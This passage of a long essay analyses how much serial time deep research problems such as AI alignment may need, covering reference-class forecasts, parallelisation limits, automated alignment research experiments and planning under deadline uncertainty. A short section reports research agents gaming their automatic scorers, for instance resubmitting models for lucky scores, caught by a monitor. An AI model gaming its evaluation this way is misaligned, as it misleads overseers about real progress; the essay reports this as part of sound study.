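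Possible start dates can be thousands of years apart. For AGI, Davidson considers 1956, when AI became a research field, but also 2000, when computers with roughly the power of a brain became affordable, and 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent reasoning with symbols. One could even argue for 5000 BC, because people have always tried to make their work easier. If every year since then counted equally, those years would outweigh any starting estimate. Davidson therefore gives earlier years less weight, according to population, economic growth or technological progress, and the whole period before 1956 then counts for only 139 to 220 modern years. A similar adjustment would make sense for a research problem that two people worked on for thirty years before a hundred joined them.

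The answer depends mostly on the first-trial probability, which Davidson again estimates from reference classes. The table's 1 in 170 is Davidson's estimate from mathematical conjectures, and is AI Impacts' 117-year half-life written as a yearly chance. Davidson thought conjectures had the best data of the four classes considered, but the least relevance to AGI. The class Davidson found most relevant was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. Davidson lists 11 such successes, with a median time of 75 years, and then has to allow for the failures the list leaves out. The method is useful for updating an estimate consistently, but much of its evidence is the same as before.

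The forecaster also has to decide what counts as a trial. If each calendar year is a trial, doubling the number of researchers doesn't change the number of trials. If trials are based on labour, a growing field gets through more of them each year. Davidson's old central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% with calendar years, 8% with trials based on researcher-years and 15% with trials based on computing power. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether time or resources limit progress. Calendar years are the better unit for a problem with a long serial chain, so a forecaster who doesn't know the problem's serial depth doesn't know which unit to use.

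### Published judgements of difficulty

AI alignment has no list of similar problems with known solution dates, so people mostly rely on judgement. Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, described possible difficulties ranging from building a steam engine to solving P versus NP. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* turns this idea into a scale, on which each level names a technique that would be enough to align a very powerful system. At level 2, training the system on people's ratings of its behaviour is enough. At level 6, overseers also need tools that detect deception from the system's internal workings. Level 8 requires a theory worked out in advance, because experiments would be useless or too dangerous, and at level 10 alignment is impossible.

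Later techniques build on earlier ones, but researchers can work on several levels at the same time, so the levels are not steps to be completed in sequence. The essay describes substantial work already under way on levels 4 to 6. The author also doesn't claim that higher levels take longer to reach. Tools for looking inside AI systems might be easier to develop than the supervision methods ranked below them. The scale gives only an order, and the author suspects that the gaps between levels 5 and 6 and between 7 and 8 are larger than the others. Even someone who assigned a probability to each level would need a separate estimate of how many years each technique takes to develop.

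Three other published estimates don't give a probability distribution over the serial depth of alignment. Soares's 25 years is a single number in a toy model, Cotton-Barratt's log-uniform distribution is over total effort, and Davidson's probabilities are for when AGI arrives.

In mathematics, some expert guesses come closer to estimating serial time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a collection of open problems, and the mathematicians who contributed them estimated how long the person best able to solve each one would need for a 50% chance of success. They also estimated how many mathematicians had seriously tried each problem, with answers from 2–4 up to 50–100. Someone working alone has to do all the work in sequence, so the time they need for a given solution is at least its serial time at the same pace. The guess is therefore closer to an upper limit on the median serial time than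 to the serial time itself, but it is more useful than a proof date because it leaves out the years when nobody worked on the problem.

### How errors combine

When an expert multiplies a guess at the number of steps by a guess at the time per step, the errors multiply too, but the combined error is usually smaller than the worst case.

In the earlier example of 8 steps of one year each, the serial time reaches the extremes of under a year and 72 years only if both figures are off by a factor of three in the same direction. Suppose the expert is 90% sure that each figure is right to within that factor. If the errors are independent and follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, their squares add:

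Combined factor = 3 to the power √2, or about 4.7

The 90% range for the serial time is therefore from 1.7 to 38 years. The result changes if the two errors are correlated:

| Correlation between the errors | Combined factor either way | 90% range for the serial time | Chance of more than 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3 | 2.7 to 24 years | 0.3% |
| 0 | 4.7 | 1.7 to 38 years | 2.6% |
| 0.5 | 6.7 | 1.2 to 54 years | 6% |
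| 1 | 9 | 0.9 to 72 years | 9% |

Estimates of the number of steps remaining and the length of each step are likely to be negatively correlated when people disagree only about what counts as a step, because someone who divides the same work into twice as many steps should make each one half as long. They are likely to be positively correlated when a field is missing some basic concept, since researchers would then underestimate both.

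Even if the expert learned the exact number of steps, the 90% range would shrink only from a factor of 4.7 to a factor of three, because the time per step would be as uncertain as before.

The result is also very sensitive to overconfidence. If the expert's factor-of-three ranges contain the truth only half the time, instead of 90%, the real 90% range for the serial time is a factor of about 44 either way, and the chance of more than 50 years rises from 2.6% to about 21%. The lognormal fit to famous conjectures has a 90% range of about a factor of seven either way. An expert who gives a much narrower range for an unsolved problem should be able to explain why it is more predictable than those conjectures were.

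## Whether more or faster researchers can shorten the chain

Any estimate of serial time assumes a pace of work, usually that of today's researchers. AI may change that pace, since it can supply far more researchers than a field could hire, and they may also think faster than people. How much this shortens a long chain depends on what the new researchers do. They can split up independent tasks, make rival attempts at the same task, finish each step sooner, or find a route with fewer steps.

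Splitting tasks brings the total time closer to the serial time but never below it. In the earlier problem of 100 one-year tasks with a longest chain of 8, doubling a team of 50 helps far less than doubling its speed or halving the chain:

| Team | At least (years) | At most (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 workers | 8 | 9.8 |
| 100 workers | 8 | 8.9 |
| 50 workers, each twice as fast | 4 | 4.9 |
| 50 workers, with the longest chain cut from 8 tasks to 4 | 4 | 5.9 |

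Rival attempts are harder to place in this table, because they help with some causes of delay and do nothing about others.

### Rival attempts

When several teams try to solve the same problem, only one has to succeed. Watt's *An Analytic Model for Colluding Processes* calls this "OR" parallelism. It calls splitting a job into parts "AND" parallelism, because the job needs every part.

Suppose a problem takes five years of unavoidable work plus a wait for a lucky idea. One team has the same chance of finding the idea in each year of searching, and waits 20 years on average. N independent teams cut the average wait to 20/N years, but the work still takes five years.

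| Teams | Average time to a solution (years) | Team-years of work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 |
| 10 | 7 | 70 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 520 |

Using ten teams removes most of the delay caused by bad luck. Adding ninety more saves less than two years and uses 450 extra team-years. No number of teams can finish in under five years.

These figures also depend on the teams sharing results. Suppose the same 25 years consists of five steps, each with one fixed year and a random wait that averages four. If the first team to finish a step tells the others immediately, and they all start the next step together, ten teams take 7 years on average. If each team works through the whole chain in secret, the quickest of the ten takes about 13.7 years, because a single team has to be lucky on several steps.

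Watt's more surprising result is that trying several methods at once can save time even when they share a single processor or researcher. Suppose a researcher has five possible approaches, and each will independently take either one year or fifty, with equal probability. Picking one and sticking to it takes 25.5 years on average. Dividing the time equally among all five takes 12.7 years on average, because the researcher finishes within five years unless all five approaches would take fifty.

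Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, a study from the think tank RAND, suggested that the US Air Force run parallel projects early in development, when each one is cheap. The case for this was clearest when the technical advance was large. The same approach seems right for deep problems, as long as the projects take different routes. If the length of each route to a solution is log-uniform from 5 to 125 years, and independent of the others, a single route has a median of 25 years and the shortest of ten has a median of about 6. Ten teams on the same route can't shorten the chain, and most of the gain from different routes disappears if they all need the same missing concept.

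### The parallelization penalty

Economists usually describe the diminishing returns from adding researchers with a single number, λ. A field with N times as many researchers makes progress N to the power λ times as fast, and λ is below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress within a decade, uses λ = 0.75. At that value, ten times as many researchers make progress about 5.6 times as fast, compared with about 2.5 times if λ were 0.4.

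| Increase in researchers | Speed-up with λ = 0.4 | Speed-up with λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.5 times | 5.6 times |
| 50 times | 4.8 times | 19 times |
| 100 times | 6.3 times | 32 times |
| 10,000 times | 40 times | 1,000 times |

The right value of λ for AI researchers is uncertain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions a finding that about half of the apparent loss comes from a fall in average ability, since the most able people enter research first. Copies of an AI system don't get less able as their number grows, so λ might be closer to 1 for them. But copies tend to have the same ideas, which would lower λ. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies λ to labour and computing power combined, so doubling both still less than doubles the rate of progress.

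The formula can't be right for very large teams, because it has no minimum time for a project. With λ = 0.75, it implies that about 190,000 times as many researchers would finish a 25-year project in a day.

The 100-task problem shows what goes wrong. Graham's upper limit on the time is 8 + 92/P years for P workers. This gives λ, the percentage gain in speed from hiring 1% more people, at each team size.

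| Workers | λ at that size |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.10 |

Someone who measured λ on a team of ten and applied it to a team of a thousand would expect far too much.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the same point about technology as a whole in a footnote, crediting the economist Phil Trammell. A growing population of AI researchers might do the most divisible work first, until little remains but waiting for experiments that have to run in sequence. To represent this, the footnote replaces the power law with a logarithm that has the same λ of 0.75 at today's level of effort. Ten million times as much research effort then makes technology advance about 13 times as fast. With the power law, it would advance about 180,000 times as fast, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. Present data can't be used to choose between the two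 formulas, because nobody has ever increased research effort by anything like that much. The paper still forecasts a century of progress in a decade, partly because fields such as mathematics and computer science depend less on slow experiments.

### Trammell's ceiling

Trammell takes the idea further and argues that at any moment a field can use only so much research effort. A robot factory can't double its productivity in ten minutes, however many of today's engineers join the team. They have to find possible improvements, implement them and test them, probably several times. With a good enough simulator of the production line, they could run many tests at once, but somebody has to build the simulator first.

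Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology", which includes anything that helps people divide research, coordinate it and combine the results. One example is the software that Anthropic, an AI company, has developed for running teams of AI agents. A field's progress depends on whichever is scarcer, its supply of researchers and equipment or its ability to use them in parallel. Trammell thinks researchers have usually been scarcer, but automation could make them so plentiful that the ability to use them in parallel starts to limit progress.

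What happens then depends on how fast the ceiling rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as the supply of research effort, it makes no difference, and the usual models of AI improving itself still apply.
- If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates without limit, but more slowly.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising.

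Suppose a field uses 1% of the research effort it could absorb. If its effort doubles every three months and the amount it can absorb doubles every year, the field reaches that ceiling after about 2.2 years. From then on, its useful effort doubles only once a year, however many more researchers it adds.

Researchers can't avoid serial work by trying every possibility at once. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters were a single bit, there would be 2 to the power 10 trillion possible models, and light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross the storage needed for them. In actual AI research, experiments also take time to run, and researchers have to avoid duplicating each other's work. AI agents may coordinate much better than people, since a new agent can start with all the information the others have. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling a lot, but only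 once. The agents' shared biases are also a problem. A hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, get a more dramatic result. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors leads to a singularity (growth that accelerates without limit) within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. But Trammell says economists' models have so far left out parallelization technology, and if the ceiling rises slowly, six years would be too short an estimate.

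Tasks that only people can do set a separate limit on research capacity. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research in which AI can do a fraction α of the tasks and people have to do the rest. The parameter σ, which is below 1 here, measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for a shortage on another. Even with unlimited computing power, research capacity can't exceed human capacity divided by (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)). If AI can do 90% of the tasks and σ is 0.5, the limit is 100 times what people could do alone. If σ is close to zero, it is only about 10 times. This limit would apply even to research with no serial chain, because people would run out of time for their share of the work.

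Nobody has measured Trammell's ceiling. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and seeing when extra agents stop helping. Repeating the experiment with better coordination tools would show how far the ceiling moves. Without a fixed period, progress might slow only because the remaining improvements are harder to find. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has compared agents' contributions to the public NanoGPT speedrun with human progress over time. The speedrun's history can show how useful agents are, but it doesn't separate the effect of the number of contributors from that of the task's growing difficulty.

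In the underlying paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, Trammell suggests another test based on the speedrun's history. If past improvements work equally well without one another, people could have discovered them at the same time. If they help only in combination, people probably had to discover them in sequence. This test would come closer to measuring serial depth than the data on mathematical conjectures does, because it uses the steps themselves.

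### Faster steps

Speeding up each step shortens even a chain that nobody can divide. In 2023 Lukas Finnveden estimated how much alignment research an AI company could do if it had a lead over its competitors, stopped making its systems more capable and put its computers to work on alignment instead. Finnveden assumed that each automated researcher would think five times as fast as a person and work 24 hours a day instead of 8, so it would do 15 months of work in a month. The company would have about 15,000 of them. (The stated assumptions actually give about 46,000, because the calculation counts the longer working day in each researcher's speed but leaves it out of the total.)

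Finnveden admitted to more or less guessing how many tokens, or word fragments, an AI needs to match a second of human research. For a long chain, the fifteenfold speed matters more than the number of researchers. If every part of every step went 15 times as fast, a 25-year chain would take 20 months. But part of each step may be spent waiting for an experiment to finish or for a person to check the result. Finnveden warned that relying on human supervisors could greatly reduce the gain.

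| Share of each step that is waiting | 25-year chain with thinking 15 times as fast | With thinking that takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.7 years | 0 |
| 5% | 2.8 years | 1.3 years |
| 20% | 6.3 years | 5 years |
| 50% | 13.3 years | 12.5 years |

If half of each step is waiting, even infinitely fast thinkers would only halve the time. They could use the time they save to design better experiments, which might mean fewer rounds of waiting. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts this, and argues that when experiments are the bottleneck, it is worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human thought to choosing the right ones.

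### Anthropic's automated researchers

Researchers have already tried automating alignment research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 worked on how to train a strong AI model using only the judgements of a weaker one. This resembles the problem of people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

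Two human researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached 0.23. The nine agents then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. The agents shared their findings on a forum and could submit results to an automatic scorer as often as they liked.

The best method also worked on new datasets, scoring 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on coding. When the company tried one of the leading methods on a larger model with its production training system, it found no significant improvement. The human baseline was fairly weak, since it came from two people who had a week to adjust others' published methods.

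*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical write-up by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that agents who all started from the same instructions soon converged on a few ideas, such as having the model train on its own answers. Giving each agent a different vague starting direction led to faster progress and a higher final score, but telling them exactly what steps to follow made them perform worse. A hundred agents with the same idea are closer to one attempt than to a hundred, so this is some evidence that there is a parallelization penalty and that simple changes can reduce it.

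Wen and colleagues write that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of research into hours, but their experiment didn't test this. Each training run took up to two hours, so an agent that needed forty runs in sequence could take more than three days, no matter how many other agents worked in parallel.

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested AI agents on ten alignment problems, including deception, flattery and giving in to attempts to bypass safety training (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They repeatedly proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about 30 minutes, and received a score from public benchmarks. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. They also outperformed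 the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten problems. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 an hour for the people.

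But the people couldn't test their ideas and improve them, while the agents tried about 150 methods per problem and kept the best. Chen and colleagues say that this isn't a direct comparison, and that taking the best of so many noisy scores biases the agents' result upwards. A better reading is that the agents were good at repeating a short cycle of testing and improvement many times. They tried 163 methods for deception, or about 33 per agent. If each trial had taken a week instead of half an hour of training, 33 consecutive trials would have taken nearly eight months.

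Chen and colleagues also worry that harder failures may appear only after an AI has worked on something for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to see them reliably. Alignment would then progress more slowly than capabilities, where feedback comes sooner.

The August evidence on working together is mixed. When the agents couldn't read one another's results, their score on flattery fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, but each version was run only once. Starting five agents from different human ideas didn't help, which seems at odds with the April result. The August agents shared a literature review, so they may have needed less help finding directions. Neither study's main comparison varied the number of agents, so neither gives a value for λ.

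### Research without a score

Anthropic deliberately chose problems that a computer could score for both experiments, but agents still tried to cheat. In April, one noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and told the strong model to pick it without consulting the weak teacher. In August, a monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, most of them for resubmitting the same model to try to get a higher score by luck. The researchers caught and excluded these cases, but they might not have known what to look for if the measure of success had been less clear.

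In the fifth essay of the 2025 series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith divides research by how people judge its results. Some work is judged by whether a number goes up. Empirical science takes more judgement, but experiments can show that somebody is wrong. Conceptual research, such as working out what it means for an AI to have a goal, can often be judged only by thinking and arguing about it.

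Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the empirical part of alignment research and more worried about the conceptual part, because people have a poor record of agreeing on which conceptual work is good. He proposes automating empirical research first and using it to improve how everything else is evaluated. For instance, automated researchers could run many experiments on how to detect deception or how to judge arguments too complex for one person. He thinks building an AI that safely does alignment research as well as the best people probably doesn't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test.

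If so, people may have a shorter route than the one in Soares's toy model. They would only have to reach a trustworthy automated researcher, which could then take the remaining steps faster. Those steps would still take time, though, and Carlsmith lists running out of time as one way the plan could fail even after producing such a researcher. He therefore still wants AI companies to be able to slow down. He also allows that conceptual research might be easier to automate than experiments, since it doesn't involve waiting for physical processes.

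Poor evaluation also makes rival attempts less useful. Suppose only one of ten attempts is correct, and reviewers always accept a correct answer but also accept 1% of wrong ones. An answer that passes review is then very likely correct. If only one of 10,000 attempts is correct, reviewers accept about 100 wrong answers along with the right one, and somebody still has to find it among them. A field that multiplies its attempts by a thousand therefore also needs far more reliable checking.

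### The proofs of autumn 2026

Mathematicians can check proofs almost perfectly, at least when they write them in a language such as Lean. In autumn 2026, AI systems solved several mathematical problems that people had worked on for decades or longer.

The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds. In September, Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* reported that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had found a solution in 88 hours by showing that a smooth outside force can cause this breakdown. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, 167 years after Bernhard Riemann proposed it. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, November 2026) reported that a research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about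 the limits of quantum computers, on the third day of a run.

These results show that how long a problem has been open is a poor measure of how many steps remain. The remaining steps for Navier–Stokes took at most 88 hours at the agents' pace. If an agent works through a step 50 times as fast as a person, that is at most 4,400 hours of sequential human thought, or a little over two working years, far less than the time the problem had been open.

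We can't tell from the 88 hours how much of the speed-up came from using more researchers and how much from using faster ones. The agents ran for a total of about 880,000 hours, or 100 years. If they were all making independent attempts with the same constant hazard rate, a single agent would have needed about 100 years on average, so using many agents saved almost all of that time. If nearly all of them were redundant, one agent could have finished in 88 hours, and the speed-up came entirely from the agents' speed and ability. The answer is presumably somewhere in between, and OpenAI could learn a lot by running the same system with 100 agents.

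We also don't know how many steps people had already taken. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies seeing that work, and says that Buckmaster's use of its coding tool in the previous two months couldn't have influenced its model. If Buckmaster is right, the 88 hours cover only the end of a chain that he and Alpöge had already started. Even if OpenAI is right, its agents began with everything mathematicians had published about the equations, and the other two proofs also started from published work. The three proofs show how fast AI can finish a chain from where people had left it in 2026, but they are much weaker evidence of how long the whole chain would have taken from the beginning.

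Successful runs also attract more attention than failed ones. The public attempt on P versus NP produced hundreds of correct lemmas in twenty hours but no answer. Without knowing how many problems the companies tried, we can't work out how often a hard problem can be solved in a few days.

Still, these proofs should make people less confident that an old theoretical problem needs decades more of serial work. Soares's examples of serial research came largely from mathematics, where several of the hardest-looking problems were solved within days once enough capable agents worked on them. The proofs are weaker evidence about alignment. In mathematics, agents can use Lean to check an argument within minutes, so they can take thousands of steps in sequence without waiting for a person. Nobody has a program that can check whether a definition of "what people intend" is right. If a person needs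 a month to evaluate each new definition, a chain of 60 definitions takes five years of review, however quickly AI proposes them.

Mathematicians also knew exactly what they were trying to prove. In alignment, finding the right statement of the problem may be a large part of the chain. AI could help with that too, but the autumn's proofs aren't direct evidence that it will.

### Whether AI research has sped up

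AI research lies between these cases. Programs can score many of its results, but training runs take time and people still choose much of what to do. Google DeepMind reported that its own progress hadn't sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and it attributed one new model's unusually good score to more computing power and investment.

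A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, gave a different account. He called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, in an interview quoted in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026). Both accounts could be true if AI's help had only just begun to matter, or if it was keeping progress steady as improvements became harder to find. The October report seems the better evidence on how fast research was moving because it compared measurements over time, but it offers little evidence about a company whose AI needs less human steering.

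In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. If the chasm lasts, the steps in mathematics will keep getting shorter, while the need for human judgement will still slow open-ended research. If people spend a fifth of each step in a 25-year chain checking results, the chain would then take at least five years even if AI did everything else instantly, unless AI also found a better way to check results or a route with fewer such steps.

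## How a wide distribution changes the split between urgent and patient work

AI may cut a 25-year chain of research to five years, or the chain may still take most of the 25 years because people have to judge each step. A planner who can't tell which will happen needs a mix of work that does reasonably well either way. The right mix depends on how much an extra year is worth, which depends on how wide the distribution over serial time is.

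### The value of one more year

Suppose a problem's serial time is exactly 20 years. As in Soares's toy model, an extra year then matters only at the threshold, where moving the deadline from 19 years to 20 raises the chance of success from 0 to 100%.

A log-uniform distribution of serial time from 2 to 200 years also has a median of 20. With this distribution, each extra year adds about 2.2 percentage points to the chance of success near year 10 and about 0.4 near year 50. The table includes a narrower distribution with the same median.

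| Deadline near | Points added per year if the chain takes exactly 20 years | Log-uniform from 10 to 40 years | Log-uniform from 2 to 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Year 15 | 0 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| Year 20 | 100 | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| Year 50 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

A planner who relies on a point estimate can overvalue or undervalue extra time. With an estimate of 20 years and a deadline in 19, the planner would sacrifice almost anything for one more year, though under the wide distribution that year may add only about one percentage point to the chance of success. With a deadline in 10 years, the same planner would give up, though the wide distribution gives a 35% chance of success and every extra year raises it.

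Labour works the same way. If the total work is uncertain by a factor of 100, a funder who adds 10% to a field's effort raises the chance of success by about two percentage points. Someone would need to know the difficulty quite precisely to justify claiming that one more push will solve a field's problem. Any one push will probably not decide the outcome, but the gain may still justify the cost if the stakes are high enough.

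Uncertainty about the deadline also spreads the value of extra time across many years. If the chain takes exactly 20 years but the deadline is equally likely to fall anywhere from 10 to 30 years away, an extra year raises the chance of finishing in time by five percentage points.

### Four cases

The next table uses hypothetical values, with a serial time of either 5 or 25 years and a deadline either 10 or 40 years away.

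| | Deadline in 10 years | Deadline in 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| Chain takes 5 years | Urgent research matters most | Somebody will probably solve the problem anyway |
| Chain takes 25 years | Postponing the deadline matters most | Slow research started now matters most |

If the chain takes 5 years and the deadline is in 10, researchers have 5 years to spare, so success depends on getting enough people to work soon. If the chain takes 5 years and the deadline is in 40, the field has time to fail several times and start again, and today's work will probably be redundant. If the chain takes 25 years and the deadline is in 10, research started today finishes 15 years too late. If the chain takes 25 years and the deadline is in 40, researchers have 15 years to spare, but a single false start could use them up.

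Suppose a planner gives the shorter serial time and the shorter deadline a 60% chance each, and treats the two as independent. The most likely combination, a 5-year chain with a 10-year deadline, has a probability of only 36%. A planner who reports only that combination leaves out three others with a total probability of 64%.

Averages are also a poor guide. The average serial time is 13 years and the average deadline is 22 years away, a gap of nine years, but none of the four cases has exactly that gap. A donor who saves for nine years because of that figure, and only then starts the research, will finish in time only if the deadline is late, a 40% chance. Starting at once succeeds in three of the four cases, a 76% chance, provided there is enough labour.

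Correlation between serial time and deadline changes the weights a lot, even though each separate 60% stays the same:

| Correlation | Both short | Short chain, late deadline | Long chain, near deadline | Both long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 24% | 36% | 36% | 4% |
| 0 | 36% | 24% | 24% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 12% | 12% | 28% |

The length of the chain and the time until the deadline are positively correlated if faster AI progress shortens both, but the correlation could also be negative. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that if AI is slow to reach the point of automating its own development, it will probably also improve slowly after that. People would then have longer to use human-level AI researchers while they can still control them, so the chain might be shorter when the deadline is late.

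The sign of the correlation affects the choice between slow research and postponement. With a correlation of 0.5, the situation that favors slow research is more than twice as likely as the one that favors postponement, but with a correlation of −0.5 it is only a ninth as likely.

### Postponing the deadline

When the chain is long and the deadline is near, a short postponement may achieve nothing. In the four-case table, a postponement has to last 15 years to make a difference. With the log-uniform distribution from 2 to 200 years, every year of postponement helps, and moving the deadline from year 10 to year 25 raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points. Adding the same 15 years to a 40-year deadline raises it by only seven.

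Postponement also has drawbacks. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) models them from the standpoint of people already alive. Bostrom assumes that their average remaining life is 40 years without superintelligence, and about 1,400 years if superintelligence goes well and cures ageing. In a typical year of waiting, about one person in 40 dies before seeing the benefit. Bostrom found that the longest waits make sense when safety research progresses at an intermediate-to-slow rate. If progress is fast, the risk soon becomes low enough to go ahead, and if progress is extremely slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to be worthwhile.

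Bostrom's basic model has the risk falling at a steady rate, but the log-uniform distribution gives a more uncomfortable result. Suppose that launching superintelligence before the problem is solved kills everyone, and that nobody can tell whether it is solved. With Bostrom's figures for length of life, and without discounting later years, the best time to launch is after about 19 years, when the chance of disaster is still 51%. The average remaining life is then about 440 years. If a reliable test showed when the problem was solved, people could wait exactly as long as necessary, and the average would rise to about 770 years.

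Bostrom draws a similar lesson from a version of the model with imperfect safety tests, concluding that it is better to choose in advance a policy for responding to the results than a launch date. The short waits also depend on counting only living people. Bostrom found in earlier work that very long delays can be worthwhile if future generations count too.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest in the weeks and months after a highly capable system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. If so, a pause at that point is worth more than an equally long pause earlier. The later pause helps much less if the chain consists of conceptual steps that don't need the system and would take another 20 years.

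### Ord's wide distribution over the deadline

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody should plan around a single date for transformative AI. He loosely defines this as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific progress. His median is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. Well-informed people disagree too much for a narrow range to be reasonable, and many of them have wide ranges too. Daniel Kokotajlo, known for expecting powerful AI soon, considered 2028 the most likely year for AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work, but gave only a 27% chance of it arriving by then. His 80% interval ran from 2027 to beyond 2050.

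Ord's example of slow work is writing a book, which takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have some effect. He thinks there is a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives within five years, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He once thought there wasn't enough time left for another book, but now thinks he overrated that argument. He guesses that if someone's best project would take five to ten years to have an effect, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for the chance that transformative AI arrives first.

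Ord's probabilities all concern the deadline. The time needed to write a book is fairly predictable, but nobody knows how much serial time a deep research problem needs. The next table combines Ord's figures for the deadline, interpolated between the points he gives, with three assumptions about serial time. It also assumes that the deadline and serial time are independent, that labour is plentiful, and that AI doesn't speed up the research.

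| Serial time | Chance of finishing if work starts now | If work starts in 10 years | If work starts only once the deadline is known to be within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 80% | 46% | 80% |
| 25 years | 36% | 30% | 0% |
| Log-uniform from 2 to 200 years | 44% | 29% | 28% |

A fixed ten-year delay does more harm to the 5-year chain than to the 25-year one, because Ord puts so much probability on the next 15 years. However, the last column shows that if people could count on ten years' warning, they could wait for it and still finish a 5-year chain in time, but not a 25-year one. The possibility of a long chain is therefore still a reason to start work now, even for someone who thinks the deadline is probably far away.

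Ord doubts that we will get clear warning and expects the uncertainty to last until the events happen. If he is right, both chains should start now. He recommends that governments and academics give the near deadline somewhat more weight than its probability alone justifies, because the world is least prepared for it. He thinks people who already work on AI risk are doing this, and may be overdoing it.

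### Cotton-Barratt's two models

An older argument for giving near deadlines extra weight comes from Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015). Many people will be able to work on a late risk, but only people working today can do anything about an early one. If returns diminish, an hour of work achieves more on the risk that will receive less work in total. This argument is partly a reply to Ord's advice to leave most research on specific risks until later.

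Cotton-Barratt compared work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years ("soon") with work aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years away ("later"). The value of extra work is the probability of facing the problem times the chance that the work solves it. For a problem of very uncertain difficulty, that chance is roughly inversely proportional to the total effort the problem will receive. The ratio of the two values is therefore:

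Value of soon work / value of later work = (p<sub>soon</sub>/p<sub>later</sub>) × (n<sub>soon</sub>/n<sub>later</sub>) × (r<sub>later</sub>/r<sub>soon</sub>)

Here p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant today's work will be, and r is the total effort each case will receive. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, where Cotton-Barratt worked, gave median estimates of 0.22, 1.5 and 10 for the three ratios. Their product is 3.3, so work aimed at the soon case came out about three times as valuable, even though the later case was four to five times as likely.

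The second model assumes that work attracts more work. If a field grows exponentially and somebody adds 1% to it now, it stays 1% larger. With logarithmic returns, that 1% is worth the same whenever the deadline falls, so the comparison depends on how much work each case has already had, not on total future effort. The median estimate was that the later case had received three times as much. The ratio is then 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which makes later work about 1.5 times as valuable as soon work.

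Cotton-Barratt chose the models to err in opposite directions and concluded only that the two kinds of work have similar value, with a weak case for more soon work. Even that conclusion may be too precise, because the ratio in the first model ranges from 0.12 with all the lowest individual estimates to about 150 with all the highest.

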